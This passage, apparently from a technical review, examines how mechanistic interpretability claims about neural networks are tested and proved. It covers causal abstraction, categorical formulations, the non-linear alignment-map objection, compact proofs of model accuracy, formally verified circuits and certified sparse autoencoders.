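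One success is weak evidence, however. Suppose a second network computes $k = b + c$ first and then returns $a + k$. Its outputs are always the same as the first network's, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. If a researcher mistakes $k$ for $S$ and does the same swap, $k$ becomes 11 and the network returns 1 + 11 = 12. This matches the prediction only because $a$ and $c$ both rise by 3 from the base to the source. With the source (4, 5, 7), the predicted output is still 12, but the second network returns 13. Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction, which they call *interchange intervention accuracy*.

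Even a perfect score covers only hidden values that some input produces. Suppose the inputs are never negative and the network returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) + c$. No swap can make $h$ negative, so the explanation predicts the result of every swap correctly. But if we set $h$ to −5 directly, with $c = 3$, the network returns 3 and the explanation predicts −2. A researcher could make the explanation fit by deciding that every negative $h$ stands for $S = 0$, which changes the prediction to 3. The rule that translates the network's values into the explanation's values is the *alignment map*, and whether an explanation passes depends heavily on how freely researchers may choose it.

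### The swap as a natural transformation

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate this theory in the language of compositional models. Their main addition is a list of *queries*, the questions someone wants to ask of a model, such as "what is the output for this input?" or "what is the output for this base if $S$ comes from that source?" Each query has a diagram, and each model turns the query into a concrete function.

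Let $Q_H$ be the explanation's function for a query, $Q_L$ the network's function for the corresponding query, and $\tau$ the alignment map. The explanation is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau$$

for every query on the list. For the interchange test, the equation looks like this:

```
 base ─────[  network:   ]
           [   take h    ]───[ τ ]─── answer
 source ───[ from source ]

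                     =

 base ─────[ τ ]───[ explanation: ]
                   [    take S    ]─── answer
 source ───[ τ ]───[ from source  ]
```

In the addition example, the network and the explanation use the same numbers, so $\tau$ changes nothing and both sides give 12. Suppose instead that a network represents every number by ten times its value. Its base input is (10, 20, 30), its source input is (40, 50, 60), and $\tau$ divides by ten. On the upper route, the swap gives 90 + 30 = 120, which $\tau$ turns into 12. On the lower route, $\tau$ first turns the inputs into (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the explanation gives 12.

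This equation is the defining condition of a natural transformation. One functor sends each query to the network's function, another sends it to the explanation's function, and $\tau$ translates between them. Calling an abstraction a natural transformation therefore means that the interchange test, or whichever other test is on the list, always succeeds. The categorical form does not change which experiments a researcher has to run.

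It does show how several earlier definitions are related. Lorenz and Tull obtain them from the same equation by changing the list of queries:

| Notion | Queries that have to agree |
|---|---|
| Interchange abstraction | Swaps that use values from other inputs |
| Constructive abstraction | Setting the chosen variables to any values at all |
| Counterfactual abstraction | Several "what if" questions about the same case |
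| Exact transformation | Any chosen set of interventions, even if single variables have no counterparts |

The ReLU network satisfies the first condition but fails the second if $\tau$ leaves $h$ unchanged. Researchers who say that a network "implements" an algorithm can mean either condition, and the table makes it easy to ask which one they mean. Agreement on inputs and outputs alone, without testing hidden values, would be weaker than all four.

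### Upward, downward and distributed abstractions

Lorenz and Tull illustrate another distinction with an example from earlier work. A detailed model has 99 voters, whose votes on a petition depend on two advertisements. A simpler model records only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and the petition passes if the total is above 49. Suppose an intervention makes exactly 20 people in the first group vote yes, and the other groups cast 18 and 15 yes votes. The total is 53, so the petition passes in both models.

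There are about 573 million ways to choose those 20 people, and all of them correspond to one intervention on the simpler model. A map between specific interventions therefore has to go from the detailed model to the simpler one. This is called an *upward* abstraction, and earlier papers usually presented causal abstraction this way. A *downward* abstraction maps queries that leave the values unspecified. It maps "set the first group's total" to "set the votes of voters 1 to 33", so each query on the simpler model has a single counterpart in the detailed model.

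Lorenz and Tull prove that a downward abstraction yields an upward one once someone fills in the values, provided that every value in the simpler model has a counterpart in the detailed one. They consider the downward kind more fundamental. It is also closer to the form of a circuit claim, because a researcher who claims that $h$ plays the role of $S$ makes one statement about two variables, and the expected results of individual swaps follow from it.

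Neural networks complicate this because a single variable in the explanation may be spread over many units. For example, an addition network could store $S$ and $c$ in two units, $u = S + 3c$ and $v = S - c$, and return $(u + v)/2$, which equals $S + c$. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives $u = 12$ and $v = 0$, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives $u = 27$ and $v = 3$. Swapping $S$ should still give 12, but swapping $u$ alone gives 13.5, $v$ alone 7.5, and both 15. The swap works only after a change of coordinates, with $S = (u + 3v)/4$ and $c = (u - v)/4$. Taking $S = 9$ from the source and $c = 3$ from the base then gives $u = 18$, $v = 6$ and an output of 12.

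Geiger and others had already used such *distributed* interventions in experiments. Lorenz and Tull point out that this work did not derive the intervention's form or define the kind of abstraction it was supposed to test, and they supply both the derivation and the definition. An invertible map first rewrites the network in new coordinates, and an ordinary constructive or interchange abstraction then connects the rewritten network to the explanation. The map must keep inputs separate from other variables and must not create causal loops, but it need not be linear.

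### Matching every mechanism

The categorical view also suggested a stronger condition, *mechanism-level* abstraction. The abstractions so far compare answers to queries, and an answer may depend on many parts of the network at once. A mechanism-level abstraction also assigns a piece of the network's diagram to each rule in the explanation. The equation with $\tau$ must hold for each piece, and the pieces must fit together into the network's own diagram for every query.

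We can see what this adds by giving the addition network two extra units, one carrying $a$ and the other $-a$, which both feed into the output. Their contributions cancel, so the output is still $h + c$, and setting $h$ to any value has the effect that the explanation predicts. The network therefore passes the test for constructive abstraction. But the explanation's output rule takes only $S$ and $c$, and no part of this network computes the output from $h$ and $c$ alone. This difference matters if the unit carrying $-a$ is removed, because the output then rises by $a$, which the explanation can't account for.

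Lorenz and Tull prove a necessary and sufficient condition for a constructive abstraction to reach this stronger level. For each variable in the explanation, one traces the network's wiring backwards from the units that represent it, stopping at any unit that represents one of the variable's direct causes. In a deterministic model, such as a neural network, the trace must not reach a unit that represents any other variable in the explanation. In the example, the trace from the output stops at $h$ and $c$, but it also runs through the extra units to $a$, so the condition fails. For models with random mechanisms, the traces of different variables must not share any units either.

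The theorem is the paper's most substantial new result. It reduces a question about infinitely many interventions to a question about wiring, provided that the constructive abstraction is established. It also gives an equivalent definition of mechanism-level abstraction that does not refer to interventions. If each rule holds and the pieces form a proper diagram, all the intervention results follow.

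Lorenz and Tull leave open whether most useful abstractions satisfy the condition. Most of their own examples do, including the one about voters, but trained networks seem less likely to. Most layers connect every input to every output, and the residual stream of a transformer carries information past each layer. An input will therefore nearly always have some path to the output that avoids the few units named in a circuit claim, even if that path carries almost no information. A researcher could delete such paths before applying the theorem, but would first have to show that they don't matter, which requires an intervention test or a bound.

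The paper reports no experiment on a neural network. Its closing examples concern quantum circuits, including an imagined one that guesses where a photograph was taken, and also only illustrate how a test would look. Its equations must hold exactly. The two-neuron network in the first section returned 0.187 where its explanation predicted 0.2, so by this standard the explanation is not an abstraction of the network. Lorenz and Tull call approximate versions important for machine learning and leave them to future work.

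### An error in a parallel definition

Englberger and Dhami had independently arrived at the same central idea in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (October 2025). They too define an abstraction by a functor from the explanation's diagrams to the network's and a natural transformation between the resulting functions. They also apply this definition to sparse autoencoders. If a network stores three concepts as directions in a two-dimensional space, nobody can set all three independently. Englberger and Dhami describe the autoencoder's task as finding an abstraction in which each concept has its own variable. This is a helpful way to state the goal, but they don't test whether any autoencoder achieves it.

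Lorenz and Tull say that Englberger and Dhami's definition needs a "necessary fix". The definition relies on diagrams in which each box appears at most once. Englberger and Dhami state that exactly one such diagram exists for any choice of inputs and outputs, and that it represents the effect of an intervention. In their one-sentence proof, they say that the boxes can be stacked in only one way.

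A model with two variables refutes this. Let $X$ be a coin toss and let $Y$ copy its result. There are two diagrams that take a value of $X$ and return a value of $Y$:

```
 X ──[ copy result ]── Y

 X ──●     [ toss coin ]──[ copy result ]── Y
```

The first diagram passes on the given value. The second discards it, as the dot indicates, then tosses a new coin and copies the result. If someone sets $X$ to heads, the first always returns heads, while the second returns heads half the time. Only the first represents the intervention, but neither uses a box twice, so the restricted set contains diagrams it was meant to exclude.

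Lorenz and Tull repair the definition by using a narrower class of diagrams, in which each variable has only one source and every computed value contributes to the output. They prove that the diagram is unique within this class. But the repaired definition covers less than Englberger and Dhami intended. It captures only mechanism-level causal abstraction, in the stricter version meant for random mechanisms, whereas Englberger and Dhami's main theorem equates it with a standard form of causal abstraction.

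A small counterexample has a hidden variable $Z$ that always equals 1. The detailed model computes $X = Z + 1$ and $Y = Z + 2$, while the simpler model omits $Z$ and sets $X = 2$ and $Y = 3$. In both models, setting either $X$ or $Y$ to another value leaves the other unchanged, so the simpler model is a correct constructive abstraction. To express this abstraction as a functor, however, we have to replace the boxes for $X$ and $Y$ with separate diagrams that each contain $Z$. The combined diagram then has two boxes for $Z$, while the detailed model has one box whose result it copies. These diagrams are different in a Markov category, because its rules allow random boxes. Adding a rule that every box is deterministic makes the two diagrams equal and removes the problem.

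This episode partly supports the case for formal definitions. The claim was precise enough to be refuted by a counterexample with two boxes, which left no room for argument about what anyone had meant. Few informal claims about circuits are so easy to settle. But the formal language did not keep the error out of a central theorem. The faulty step relied on what seemed obvious about stacking boxes, and diagrams encourage that kind of reasoning. A proof checker such as Lean, which Yang and Shan used for tensor expressions, would not have accepted the proof without the missing argument.

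### When the alignment map does the work

Denis Sutter and colleagues raise a more serious objection in their 2025 paper *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, and it applies to causal abstraction in any notation. Most experiments use linear alignment maps, on the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then under conditions they consider reasonable, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network.

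Their theorem has five main conditions. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text. Different inputs never produce the same hidden state in any layer. In every layer, each possible output can still result from some hidden state. The layers have enough units to match up with the algorithm's variables. Finally, the network and the algorithm give the same outputs on the task. The result depends mostly on the second condition, because a hidden state that is distinct for every input still contains all the information in the input. A sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from that state, compute the algorithm's intermediate values, and translate the result of a swap back into a hidden state that leads to the required output.

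This can happen in a network that takes three binary inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The hidden layer copies the inputs into three units, and the last layer computes the output from them in one step. One possible explanation is that the network first determines whether $a$ and $b$ differ, giving a result $S$, and then determines whether $S$ and $c$ differ. Let $\tau$ assign $S = 0$ if the first two hidden units are equal and $S = 1$ if they are not.

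With the base (0, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 0), the swap changes the hidden state to (1, 0, 1), and the network returns 0. In the explanation, $S$ becomes 1, which equals $c$, so the answer is also 0. The network and the explanation agree for every pair of inputs and every value the hidden units could be set to. But the explanation that the network compares $b$ and $c$ first passes equally well if $\tau$ reads the last two units instead. In both cases $\tau$ makes the comparison, and the hidden layer does not.

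Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in an experiment. They trained nonlinear alignment maps between language models with random weights and an algorithm for *indirect object identification*, the task of completing sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Ann gave the bill to" with the right name. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, although the models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a network that solves the task. An untrained model has learned no algorithm, so the perfect score must be due to the map.

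The categorical version has the same problem. Lorenz and Tull require $\tau$ to be deterministic and to cover all of the explanation's values, and the $\tau$ in the binary example meets both conditions. Their distributed abstractions also allow nonlinear changes of coordinates. Mechanism-level conditions do not help either. The trace from the output stops at the two units that represent $S$ and at the input $c$, and the trace from those two units stops at $a$ and $b$. Both explanations of the copying network therefore pass the strictest test in the paper. The problem remains because the theorem constrains how the parts connect but does not limit what researchers may read into each part.

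One could argue that neither explanation is wrong. The first two units affect the last layer only through whether they differ, and the explanation correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on them. That may be enough for someone who wants to edit the network, but not for someone who wants to know where the network makes the comparison. It also does little to make a perfect score on a random model informative.

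The framework of Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues offers two better answers. First, the explanation fails its check on components, unless the researcher may also redefine the label, because nobody could reconstruct "copies $a$ and $b$" from "determines whether $a$ and $b$ differ". Second, its description length includes every weight of a neural network used as a translator, which would heavily penalize the maps fitted to random models. This would help less in the binary example, because both explanations need a translator that makes only one comparison, and their descriptions are equally long.

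Description length also addresses what Sutter and colleagues call the dilemma, the lack of a principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. But it does so only after someone chooses a code, and no one has yet shown that a particular code separates real mechanisms from invented ones in trained networks. Restricting maps to linear ones is simpler, and it excludes the binary example, since no linear function of two bits indicates whether they differ. It doesn't exclude similar cases in which the algorithm is itself linear. For example, an addition network that only copies $a$, $b$ and $c$ into its hidden layer contains $a + b$ as a direction, and swapping along that direction gives all the right answers.

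### Deciding whether two networks share an interpretation

If many explanations can fit one network, checking whether two networks work the same way may be easier than explaining how either works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test this without describing the algorithm. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They build on Geiger and colleagues' causal models and prove conditions that relate shared interpretations to similar internal representations.

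Nobody can list every implementation, so the test samples some. It takes a network and changes components outside the circuit responsible for the task, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden representations into another's. In each round, the test asks of both networks whether the network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If the two share an interpretation, the answer should be yes about half the time. If they don't, it should nearly always be yes. With $s$ yes answers in $n$ rounds, the score is

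$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

For example, 110 yes answers in 100 rounds, out of a possible 200, give a score of 0.9, while 200 give 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known solutions, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote four programs based on sorting and two based on counting, turned them into transformers, and produced 100 variants of each. Scores were high for networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The test therefore detected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

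Sun and Toneva then studied indirect object identification in two families of trained language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier circuit analyses had found that Pythia models of different sizes do the task in one way and GPT-2 models in another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. However, two of the smaller Pythia models scored higher than expected against a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

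A third experiment compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next word. The score was 0.48 over all words and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar. This pattern is plausible, but in this experiment no one knew the right answer in advance.

This proposal has the most direct evidence from trained networks of any work in this section. It avoids the most serious part of Sutter and colleagues' objection by allowing only linear maps between representations, so it would distinguish a network that copies two bits from one that compares them. But this restriction depends on an assumption about how networks store information, which the test cannot check. Running the test also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and for GPT-2 and Pythia that knowledge came from earlier intervention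 experiments.

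## The case that tests and proofs do the checking, whatever the notation

A sceptic can accept every theorem in the previous sections and still deny that diagrams make circuit claims verifiable. By Joyal and Street's coherence theorem, sliding boxes and rewriting symbols prove exactly the same equations, though one proof may be much shorter than the other. Drawing a claim therefore won't make it checkable if nobody can check it in symbols.

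Facts that don't follow from the axioms also need a separate proof in either notation. For example, the output of the two-neuron network in the first section stays within 0.02 of its input because 0.98 and 1.01 are close to 1. A diagram would label its boxes with those numbers, and the proof would compare them with 1 in the same way.

Defenders of diagrams can reply that a proof has to be short enough to carry out. A computer can try all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs to a network that reads four numbers between 0 and 63. Nobody can do that for a language model, so a claim about one may be checkable in principle but not in practice until someone finds a shorter proof. Enforced types also catch mistakes, such as a key matrix written in place of a value matrix.

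This reply is right about length and types, but neither benefit is specific to diagrams. Chiang and colleagues' named axes enforce the same types in text. Facts about attention and learned weights, written in ordinary linear algebra, also made the proofs about trained networks described below much shorter.

### Doubts about applied category theory

Some published doubts are much broader than this argument. *Category theory for data science* (2019), a post on John D. Cook's blog, is cautiously optimistic about the subject but sceptical of most claims of useful applications. It quotes a joke that Jean-Pierre Serre created concise tools, which Alexander Grothendieck and his coworkers "simplified into thousands of pages of category theory". It accepts that Grothendieck used the results well, but suggests that most people would have a better chance with Serre's versions.

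The experience of Symbolica, a start-up working on symbolic reasoning, weakly supports the same view. The company hired category theorists after a position paper on deep learning by Gavranović and colleagues changed its direction. According to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), a post on the blog *The n-Category Café*, its founder was "never fully sold on category theory" and still wanted to pursue an approach using hypergraphs. That disagreement was about what to build, so it has little bearing on verification. Gavranović had defended the categorical approach in the comments on an earlier post, *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), arguing that researchers almost always attempt structured learning tasks without first defining the structures rigorously.

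In the forum thread *CT for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ardalan (2025) asked how category theory might apply to Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction, and found it unclear what the categories would be. Lorenz and Tull have since given one answer.

None of these writers makes the translation argument against circuit diagrams, but it is implicit in the practice of researchers who check circuit claims without them.

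### The same conditions without categories

The clearest example is Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They treat a network as a program that runs in steps, and its explanation as a second program with the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after step $i$ into the explanation's terms. If $t_i$ is the network's step, $h_i$ the explanation's step, and $a$ the network's state before that step on a random input, one of their conditions is

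$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_i(a)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a))\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon .$$

Computing and then translating must give the same result as translating and then computing, except on a small fraction of inputs. Without that exception, this is the same kind of equation that Lorenz and Tull call a natural transformation. Palumbo and colleagues took the idea from abstract interpretation, a 1977 method for analysing computer programs, and wrote it as ordinary function composition.

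In another test, Palumbo and colleagues replace one step of the network with the explanation's step, use a second function to translate the result back into activations, and require the network's final output to stay the same on most inputs. They also apply both tests to everything up to a given step, because small errors can build up. String diagrams allow steps side by side, but Palumbo and colleagues write that this difference "is not fundamental", since their framework can represent any computational graph.

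They check these conditions by sampling. If 1,000 random inputs produce no violation, the true violation rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. They applied this to an existing analysis of a transformer that does modular addition, and to a small transformer they trained to decide whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. In both cases they found evidence that the explanation met the conditions. The method takes little compute, but it only estimates how often an explanation fails on typical inputs. It can't rule out rare failures, and it requires an $\alpha$ for every step.

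### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to get guarantees that cover every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had a single attention head, vectors of 32 entries and no MLP. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

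The simple explanation from ordinary interpretability methods was that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4 on average. On the input 9, 9, 10, 9, the 10 therefore gets about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy barely changed.

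They turned this explanation into a *verifier*, a program that reads a model's weights and computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A mathematical argument shows that the bound is valid for any weights. The full proof consists of this argument and a record of the program's run, so its length depends mostly on how long the program takes.

The simplest verifier runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation of how the model works, but it takes about 140 trillion operations. A much shorter proof uses the model's structure. Elhage and colleagues had shown that such a model is the sum of a path through the attention head and a direct path. Since attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that the model is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler ones. For the input 12, 7, 40, 25, the simpler inputs keep 40 as the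 largest number and 25 as the last, and fill the other places using 40, 25 and only one of 12 and 7. This leaves well under a million cases to check.

Still shorter proofs rely on the learned weights. The attention that a number receives depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the list, so the verifier can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst about them. Such assumptions loosen the bound, but careful bookkeeping recovers some of the loss. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on $y$. When $y = 1$, the parts are 0 and 10 ± 1. When $y = 2$, they are 10 and 0 ± 1. The sum is never below 9, but minimizing each part separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because it combines values from different cases. If the verifier first moves the averages, 10 and 0, into the first part, it gets 10 − 1 = 9. Gross and colleagues call this the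 "mean+diff trick", and it doubled the guarantee of one of their verifiers:

| What the verifier uses | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Mainly the wiring | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The wiring and the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The researchers compared 102 verifiers, 100 of them variants of the shortest kind, and tested the approach on another 604 models trained on lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs tended to use more of the explanation and give looser bounds. The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted the model. Verifiers that treat attention scores as depending only on a number's size gave tighter bounds for models in which this was closer to true, although this relationship accounted for only 41% of the variation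 in the clearest case.

A verifier certifies accuracy, so a tight bound alone doesn't support an explanation. Trying every input gives the tightest bound without explaining anything. Getting a good bound with little computation is evidence for an explanation, because it should be hard for someone who has misunderstood the model. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues also reward short descriptions, but their measure includes a term for human interpretation that nobody knows how to compute. Operations are easy to count, but the count measures a computer's work and may be a poor guide to what a person understands.

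The table also partly supports the categorical side. Most of the reduction in computation, a factor of about four million, came from the second verifier, and the theorem behind it holds for every model with this wiring. Algebra about an architecture can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed to check a trained network. Gross and colleagues did that algebra with matrices. A tensor diagram could show the two paths equally well, but the rest of the argument concerns inequalities between averages, and deforming a diagram proves only equations.

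### Errors without structure

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was noise in the weights. The model computes its attention scores by multiplying several matrices, and the product has one dominant component, about 600 times as large as the next. Ignoring the rest of the product causes only a small error. But computing the product takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification also caused only a small error, but the bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

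The difference is between typical and worst cases. If two lists each contain 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs, multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results usually gives a total of around 0.001, because most of the terms cancel. If every pair had matching signs, the total would be 0.01. A verifier without information about the signs has to allow for 0.01, and the gap widens with longer lists and more matrices.

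Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. If so, even a perfect understanding of a network's important parts would not be enough for a compact proof. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees. The problem appeared in a model with one layer and no MLP, so larger models probably have it too.

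### Two explanations of the same networks

The best demonstration that proofs can settle a dispute about circuits concerns networks that compose permutations. A network receives two of the 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects and has to predict the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and concluded instead that each neuron sorts permutations into classes called cosets, such as the permutations that move object 2 to place 5, and that the network combines the neurons' evidence. Both papers used standard, precisely defined mathematics, so the disagreement did not come from a lack of formal notation.

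Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both explanations had missed. In a typical case, the weights contain five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each permutation of the objects rearranges these vectors. The network uses one neuron, or a group of neurons, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. When this pattern is exact, the network is equivariant in both inputs, so whether it answers correctly doesn't depend on which two permutations it receives. One run therefore checks all 14,400 pairs. Abbott and Zardini needed only the wiring of convolution to prove that it is equivariant, but here the equivariance came from training, so it is only approximate and has to be checked for each network.

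The verifier first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin between the idealized network's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one, then bounds how far the real network's margin can differ. If the ideal margin is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the difference could be 6, the verifier doesn't count that pair, even though the network may answer it correctly. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

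Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and applied two verifiers to each, one based on the coset explanation and one based on their own. The coset verifier could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Theirs guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the 100 and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. But for roughly half the networks, their verifier also guaranteed nothing. They inspected these networks and found that many deviated from their explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The failed proofs thus identified networks they did not yet understand.

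Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' intervention tests on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as in the original study. Failing those tests could have refuted the explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it. With proofs, a tight bound is strong support, but a poor bound may just mean that the verifier made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The coset explanation describes real properties of the neurons, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a better verifier might get a tighter bound from it. Someone has to translate an informal explanation into a verifier, and no theorem guarantees that the translation is fair.

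Wu and colleagues also describe related work by Chun Hei Yip and others, who explain the ReLUs in a modular addition network as approximating an integral. They use this explanation to bound the network's error far faster than by trying every input.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use criteria from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and causal circuit analysis. They find compact proofs especially promising because the method directly rewards both accuracy and simplicity. They call compact proofs a gold standard, but add that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Jaburi co-wrote the paper on permutations, so is not a neutral judge.

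### Finding circuits with guarantees

Other researchers certify less about a network's mechanism to handle more realistic networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of components that can reproduce the network's output when everything else is held at fixed values. This is only part of a circuit claim as defined at the start, because it specifies which components suffice but not what they compute.

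The usual way to find such a circuit is to remove components one by one and keep each removal if the output stays close on some sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues replace the samples with a proof. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use an existing verification program to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance within a small region around an image. A second version fixes the input and lets the removed components take any values they could have on inputs in a region.

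The tests used image classifiers from standard verification benchmarks. For a network that recognizes everyday objects, circuits found by sampling had about 16 filters on average, and fewer than half of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The proved circuits had about 19 filters and all stayed within it. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, only 19% of the sampled circuits passed. Finding a proved circuit for the object classifier took about 50 minutes, though, compared with a fraction of a second for a sampled one.

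More than one circuit in a network can be guaranteed to suffice. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components whose outputs are $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six outputs with $\oplus$, which leaves $x_2$. The first component alone is a correct circuit. The second and fourth together also form a correct circuit, since $x_1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_2$, and they don't include the first component. Both circuits remain correct if the other components take their values from any other input. A guarantee of minimal size would favour the first component, but the full network runs all six.

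The example also shows that removing components one at a time can miss a smaller circuit that works. The first three components form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under a stricter test that varies both the inputs and the removed components, if the set of allowed values meets certain conditions.

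Another uncertainty is whether a circuit depends on the examples that researchers used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing search method many times, each time deleting a random part of the example set. They keep a component only if nearly every run includes it. If $p$ is the chance of deleting each example and $\tau$ is the required share of runs, then with a chosen level of confidence the decision stays the same for any

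$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the example set. If each run deletes 90% of the examples and a component has to appear in more than 95% of runs, $r$ is 5.

Anani and colleagues applied this to three image models and to GPT-2 Small. Some of the resulting circuits in GPT-2 had up to 80% fewer connections than those from the original method, with equal or better accuracy. These experimental results are useful, but the certificate covers only stability, so a search method that returned the same arbitrary components for every example set would get a perfect certificate.

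### Certifying substitutes for language model layers

Researchers often interpret a language model by substituting a sparse autoencoder or transcoder for part of it, because the substitute's features are easier to label than the model's own neurons. A statement about one of these features describes the substitute, and it applies to the model only if the substitute behaves like the part it replaces. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used paraphrases to test whether the two behave alike, then tried to prove limits on how much they differ.

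They compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase, and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appeared in either list. For one GPT-2 autoencoder, the overlap in the worst layer fell to 0.27 (about eight or nine shared features) when they replaced a single word with a synonym, and to 0.05 (about two) when a language model rewrote the sentence. A GPT-2 transcoder was the most stable, with overlaps of 0.70 and 0.38.

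Real paraphrases may do less damage than these numbers suggest. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all paraphrases of a sentence, took the smallest box that contained them, and searched that box for the worst point. If two paraphrases give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), even though there may be no sentence that produces it. In their most striking example, a request about how to "culture" a sample loses all of its biological features. One of the permitted edits was changing "someone" to "somebody", but the search found the damaging activation, and the edited sentence has not been shown to produce it. Some changes in the features may also be correct, because the model predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

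To get a guarantee, they used *reachability analysis*, which calculates a set that is certain to contain every possible output. The two-neuron network from the first section shows how this works. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the verifier can replace each ReLU with a line plus an unknown error:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.5x + e_1, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = -0.5x + e_2, \qquad 0 \le e_1, e_2 \le 0.5 .$$

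Substituting these gives $N(x) = 0.995x + 0.98e_1 - 1.01e_2$. If the verifier treats the two errors as independent, it can only show that the network's output is within 0.51 of $x$. The true limit is 0.02, because $e_1$ and $e_2$ are always equal, so their terms nearly cancel. The verifier's bound is valid but about 25 times too loose, for the same reason that Gross and colleagues' bounds grew too fast. Checking positive and negative inputs separately would fix this example, but the number of cases can double with each additional neuron.

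Ladner and Althoff applied this approach to the difference between a layer's output and its substitute's output. They used attacks to find a lower bound on the worst error and the verifier to prove an upper bound. In an early layer of GPT-2, they certified that the autoencoder's error in any entry was below 1 on average. The upper bounds were much higher in later layers, but the attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds cannot be the whole explanation.

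They then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This reduced the certified limit by about 90%, but the limit was still typically around 50, while the activations in the box varied by only about 0.7 in either direction. The certificates indicate that retraining improved accuracy only over large enough regions. With the box shrunk to 0.01 in each direction, retraining raised the typical limit from 11 to 30.

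The guarantee about features improved much less. Of the 20 most active features, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2's own sensitivity to paraphrases, which is plausible given how often its predictions changed. But whatever the cause, someone who relies on a list of features to detect a dangerous request needs those features to stay active.

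Ladner and Althoff added steps to an existing verifier, CORA, including a shortcut that avoids handling sets with tens of thousands of dimensions. Their machine-checked proof in Lean shows that these steps are sound if CORA is correct. The proof does not cover the labels that people attach to features, so a certified autoencoder could still have a feature labelled "mold growth" that responds to something else.

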